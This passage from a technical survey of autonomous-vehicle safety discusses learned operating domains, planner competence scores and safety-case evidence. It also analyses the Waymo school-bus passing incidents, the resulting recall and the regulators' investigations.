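A kernel-based ODD describes the conditions for which the developer has data, which aren't necessarily those in which the vehicle drives safely. If a fleet has often driven through spray behind trucks and braked too late each time, spray still falls well inside the ODD. The ODD also excludes a new style of road marking, even if the vehicle handles it perfectly. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both errors and treat the learned ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case.

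Labelling records of near misses and takeovers as outside the operating domain brings the two domains closer together, but then somebody has to find and judge the failures, as in the counterexample method. A failure in heavy rain is also weak evidence about lighter rain unless the records include lighter rain too.

Affinity can also serve as a graded warning, because it falls gradually as conditions move away from the data. In slowly thickening fog, this may give the vehicle time to slow down. But at the entrance to an unfamiliar kind of tunnel, affinity can drop sharply between one measurement and the next, so distance from the data doesn't directly determine how much warning time the vehicle has.

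### Measuring a planner's experience

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, estimate whether a trajectory planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, has had enough practice for a scene. Their score is

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity).

The method represents each half-second snapshot as a graph of lanes and road users and checks it for nine patterns, such as approaching a junction or following a vehicle. If the current combination of patterns occurs c times in the training data and the developer requires n occurrences, coverage is the smaller of c/n and 1. Complexity is the average of three scores, for the variety of elements in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the movement of nearby road users. If the combination occurs 1,500 times, the developer requires 2,000, and the scene's complexity is 0.2, competence is 0.75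 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6.

The researchers trained a planner on nuPlan data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. As expected, higher competence went with lower planning error, with correlations between −0.087 and −0.103 on four measures of error. These correlations are statistically significant, but competence accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error. However, the share of paths ending more than 2 metres from the recorded one rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones. In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly stayed behind a stationary vehicle.

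The choice of patterns may explain part of this weak result. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine patterns includes the side on which traffic drives. A Boston scene can therefore have full coverage even though the planner has never trained in right-hand traffic. Counting snapshots also exaggerates experience, since 17 minutes in one queue produces about 2,000 snapshots.

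Braat and colleagues don't report how many planner errors an alarm triggered by a low competence score would catch, or how early it would catch them. For now, the score is better suited to finding gaps in training data than to stopping a vehicle.

### Human categories and a network's own limits

Written ODDs use categories that people find natural, such as rain, night or motorway, but a neural network's failures need not follow them. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues expect networks with different architectures and training data to have different weaknesses, even when they perform the same task.

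Suppose a lane-keeping network fails in 200 of 10,000 rainy runs, and all 200 are among the 500 runs where low sun reflects off the wet road. The failure rate is 2% in rain but 40% in the runs with those reflections. A "no rain" rule would stop the vehicle in 9,800 runs it can handle. The rule would also allow driving on dry, freshly sealed asphalt that reflects the sun in the same way.

This is a strong objection to using human categories alone, but monitoring is still possible. Advani's group could predict a planner's errors well by learning from past failures, but not by measuring the novelty of its camera features. A network's limits can therefore be observable even when they match neither a weather category nor the edge of the training data.

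Learning from failures still depends partly on human categories, because people choose what the simulator varies. If nobody includes reflections, the monitor has no reflection failures to learn from. Near misses and takeovers mined from recorded data can suggest conditions to add to the simulator.

Human categories such as rain also remain necessary for practical reasons. An operator has to decide in the morning whether to send the vehicles out, and can use a weather forecast only if the limits are stated in those categories rather than in the network's internal features. Retraining the network can also change those features, which would shift any limit based on them.

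A sensible arrangement is to use the written ODD as the outer limit and let the learned monitor only restrict it further, so that the vehicle drives only when both permit it. If each misses 10% of dangerous situations, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but they may miss up to 10% when both depend on the same camera. The developer therefore has to measure the combined miss rate on held-out failures.

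## Using the results in a safety case and revising them after incidents

A safety case breaks the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Each claim applies to one software release in one operational design domain (ODD). When the software or the ODD changes, the developer must reassess which claims the old evidence still supports.

### One claim and its evidence

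The claim below is invented. It concerns school buses in the United States, which extend a stop arm and flash red lights while children get on or off.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets in its ODD, release 12 stops for a school bus whose stop arm is out and stays stopped until the arm is back in. With 95% confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. |
| Evidence | No failure in 2,995 independent encounters on held-out drives; simulated tests built from mined bus stops |
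| Assumptions | The encounters are a random sample of those in the ODD; the labels show correctly when the arm was out |
| Expires when | A release changes perception, prediction or planning; the ODD gains a city or a type of bus; remote assistance changes; a vehicle passes a bus in service |

This safety case uses mined scenarios as tests. Engineers search the logs for bus stops and rerun them with release 12. The reruns show how the release handles known situations but don't give a failure rate. A coverage table supports the choice of tests. Here it needs rows for approaching from behind, from the front and from a side street, and for short and long waits.

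The figure of 1 in 1,000 is based on the vehicle never leaving a safe set in 2,995 encounters. This set contains the states in which the arm is out and the vehicle is waiting short of the bus. A single exit would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the claim would have failed. In behavioural tests, the vehicle also stays put whether the bus waits for 10 seconds or 90, and whether or not other cars drive past.

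A monitor protects against a failed assumption. If the software can't determine whether the arm is out, the vehicle stays stopped and requests input from a person.

### Reusing evidence after a software change

A developer who updates often would never finish testing if every release voided all the evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much evidence each release voids by dividing the system into components. Each component has a contract that specifies what the component must deliver if its inputs meet certain conditions. Tests, proofs or a supplier's guarantee can support a contract, and a program combines the contracts and their evidence into a safety case.

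One example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within the error limit, so the median is too, even if the camera is wrong. The developer can prove this part and use testing for the remaining conditions. In two simulated case studies, one of braking and one of a drone, combining proof with testing in this way gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

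After changing a component, the developer only has to repeat the evidence for that component. This is sound only if the contracts include everything the other components rely on.

### Standards and rules

Shinde and colleagues describe how other standards add to ISO 26262, which covers electronic faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. UL 4600 sets goals for the argument but leaves the choice of tests and pass marks largely to the developer. Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their evidence and context.

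ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads. It focuses on critical scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. ISO 34505 covers the next step, evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them. Developers who follow both standards still need, under ISO 21448, to address unknown scenarios in their safety argument and to monitor vehicles after release.

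The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires tests, reports from vehicles in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. To show at 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this criterion from driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million independent hours without a death. The United Nations' work on a regulation for automated driving systems follows a similar pattern, with a safety case, an audit, tests and reporting in service. Because such rules change, a safety case should name the edition it follows.

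The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

On 20 August 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the vehicles already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a vehicle waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

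In the first event that Waymo later traced to this defect, on 22 September, a vehicle slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same day. A Waymo vehicle approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students getting off. The two documents don't establish whether these were the same event.

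NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency considered earlier similar incidents likely because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers noticed an increased rate of such events in October and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a software update outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

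In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the public school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of these, the vehicle drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson later said that Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

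Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether a suitable fix was in place. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) formally asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software each vehicle involved in an incident was running and what part remote assistance had played. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020.

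Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It linked the defect to 12 citations issued between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The violations continued after the fix. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the district had a video from 1 December in which a Waymo vehicle passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for almost a minute. Waymo met the district that month to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). By mid-January, the district's count of violations had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

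The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) examines one event in detail. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo vehicle without passengers approached an Austin school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The weather was clear and there was no crash.

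The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected to finish it in 12 to 14 months, between January and March 2027. Its preliminary report of 3 March 2026 gives no probable cause.

NHTSA has opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had completed the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, dates the query to 6 November 2026 and reports that the total number of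 incidents is confidential.

The published counts aren't enough to work out that total. By 18 November 2025, Austin's district knew of 16 of its 24 violations. If NHTSA's list includes those 16, it must also contain at least about as many later incidents, some of which must come from other cities, from after mid-January or from Waymo's own data. Reuters gives six violations for Atlanta, while *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine since May 2025. If any of those nine occurred before the August release, that release can't have caused them.

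### Which search would have found the events

The rest of this case is analysis based on the published records. It is not a finding by NHTSA or the NTSB.

The danger measures described earlier would probably have missed many of these events, because nobody crashed, a driverless car has no safety driver to take over, and time to collision is undefined for a bus in the oncoming lanes. An encoder trained only on tracks and maps could group these events with clips of ordinary driving past a parked vehicle.

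NHTSA's information request contains a better starting point. Its definition of the behaviour includes passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is extended. As a search rule, this becomes:

- a school bus is standing still with its stop arm out;
- the subject vehicle drives alongside the bus or across its front;
- the arm is still out at that moment.

The rule shouldn't require the bus to be in the same lane or an adjacent one, since that would exclude the Atlanta approach from a side street. It also has to return vehicles that stopped first. The scene-graph method can supply the missing label, because Ramdhan and colleagues ask the image model about the stop arm in every frame, which gives the times when it was out. The search shouldn't treat a remote agent's answer as the correct label, because doing so would have excluded the event of 12 January.

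Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week. If they occurred independently, a search that found every violation would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one within two weeks. A search that found only 60% would have needed a little over three weeks for the same chance. Identifying the cause can take longer. Waymo recorded a violation on 22 September but identified the cause in October.

Tests before the release needed to run long enough. The vehicles often stopped correctly and then drove on, so a test that ended at the stop would have passed. The bus in the December video had been flashing its lights for almost a minute, four times the length of an Argoverse 2 log. For potential violations without a reportable crash, NHTSA asked for video covering at least 30 seconds before and at least 30 seconds after the violation.

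A behavioural test could have checked for the same weakness directly. The subject vehicle should stay stopped while the arm is out, even if the wait gets longer or the predicted intentions of nearby vehicles change.

### What a count of zero would have shown

Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If a perfect search of those miles had found no illegal pass, and the miles were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would have been about 3 per 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, that limit equals about one illegal pass every 17 weeks across the whole fleet. Austin alone later had 1.5 recorded illegal passes a week, 25 times that limit.

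The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first applies to the old software. It would also have included night driving and school holidays, when the vehicles met few or no stopped school buses. Stopped-bus encounters are a much better unit than miles, but even 100,000 successful encounters with the old software wouldn't have shown how the August release behaves.

A low count after the fix is also hard to interpret. Austin's total violations rose by five between 20 November and mid-January. Holidays left about five school weeks in that period, so the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations on average. If the update had made no difference, there would still have been a 24% chance of five or fewer, so we can't tell from the count whether it helped.

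Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March 2026 has a similar difficulty. A citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools close for the summer. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo also suspended service in Austin and five other cities in May because of flooding. The strength of the evidence depends on how many stopped buses the vehicles met. Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If 2,000 a week involved stopped buses and reviewers found no vehicle passing one over ten school weeks, the failure rate would be below 0.015% at 95% confidence, assuming independent encounters.

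### Which claims needed withdrawing

Waymo's safety case may word its claims differently, but a developer in its position would have had to withdraw these:

| Claim | Reason for withdrawal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from earlier releases applies to the August release | The prediction method changed | Before deployment |
| The vehicle stays stopped until the bus retracts its arm | Events from 22 September onwards | Once reviewers had confirmed the first event |
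| The November update restores this behaviour | The pass on 1 December, after the update | On receiving the video |
| Remote assistance resolves doubtful cases safely | The wrong answer on 12 January | On reviewing that event |

Some of the violations reported in November may involve vehicles that had not yet received the update, so they are weaker evidence against the third claim than the December video. The January event differs from the defect in the recall report. The vehicle sent a request for help and received a wrong answer, so correcting the right-of-way feature alone would not have prevented the pass.

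The August release also shows how evidence based on components can fail. Waymo changed the predictions, which changed the behaviour of an existing right-of-way feature that relied on them. A contract for the prediction component would have needed a condition such as "a stopped school bus with its arm out is not waiting for the subject vehicle to move". Without it, the developer could have kept the old evidence for the right-of-way feature and missed the failure.

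The claim about remote assistance needs its own test data. A developer can show remote agents recordings of bus stops where the correct answer is known and measure how often they wrongly let the vehicle proceed. If the agent and the software rely on the same camera images, they may make the same errors, so the test should include images that were difficult for the software. Until both have passed, the vehicle should keep waiting unless its own sensors also indicate that the bus has retracted its arm.

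These events involved no collisions, so they would not have required withdrawing a claim that covered only collisions. A safe set that excluded only collisions would have counted every illegal pass as a success.

### Restricting or extending the operating domain

After withdrawing a claim, a developer can restrict the ODD until there is new evidence. The hours that Austin's school district proposed would have been such a restriction. Waymo did restrict its operations in two later recalls. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim measure in the recall of vehicles that might drive into standing water. In the recall of vehicles that might enter closed motorway construction zones, it records that Waymo restricted motorway driving while developing a software fix.

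The old statistical bound doesn't automatically apply to a smaller ODD. Suppose a developer has 3,000 independent runs without a failure, 1,000 of them on motorways. The failure rate for the whole ODD is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the developer removes motorways from the ODD, only 2,000 relevant runs remain, and the bound rises to 0.15%. The restriction can also change the remaining traffic, because trips that used to take the motorway now use city streets.

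Extending the ODD requires new samples from the added part, because good results in one city don't show that the vehicle recognises another city's buses or signals. The developer should also check that the added conditions don't affect existing claims, for example when a new route brings more traffic past a school.

### Review list after a change or an incident

| What changed | Samples that are void | What to rerun |
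|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Counts of safe exits, runs and behavioural pairs, as direct evidence for the new release | Replay old inputs and compare commands; repeat the affected tests in simulation; collect new held-out drives |
| One component with its own contract | Tests of that component and of the whole system | Test the component, then every feature that uses its output |
| Offline tracker, labels or search rule | Scenario counts and their error corrections | Search the archive again; check returned and rejected clips; recalculate coverage |
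| ODD extended | None for unchanged traffic, but none of the old samples cover the new part | Mining, coverage, safe set and behavioural tests for the new part |
| ODD restricted | Samples from the removed part; bounds that pool them with the rest | Recalculate bounds from the remaining runs and check how traffic has shifted |
| Traffic, road rules or vehicle types | Samples that no longer represent current conditions | Collect a new random sample; update frequencies and weights |
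| Monitor, remote agents or their instructions | Measured rates of missed and late alarms and wrong answers | Test software and people together on held-out failures |
| Search missed a known incident | Zero counts based on that search, and its estimated recall | Correct the rule, search all releases and count encounters as well as events |
| Engineers used held-out data to develop a fix | The independent status of those data | Test the fix on drives that nobody used to develop it |
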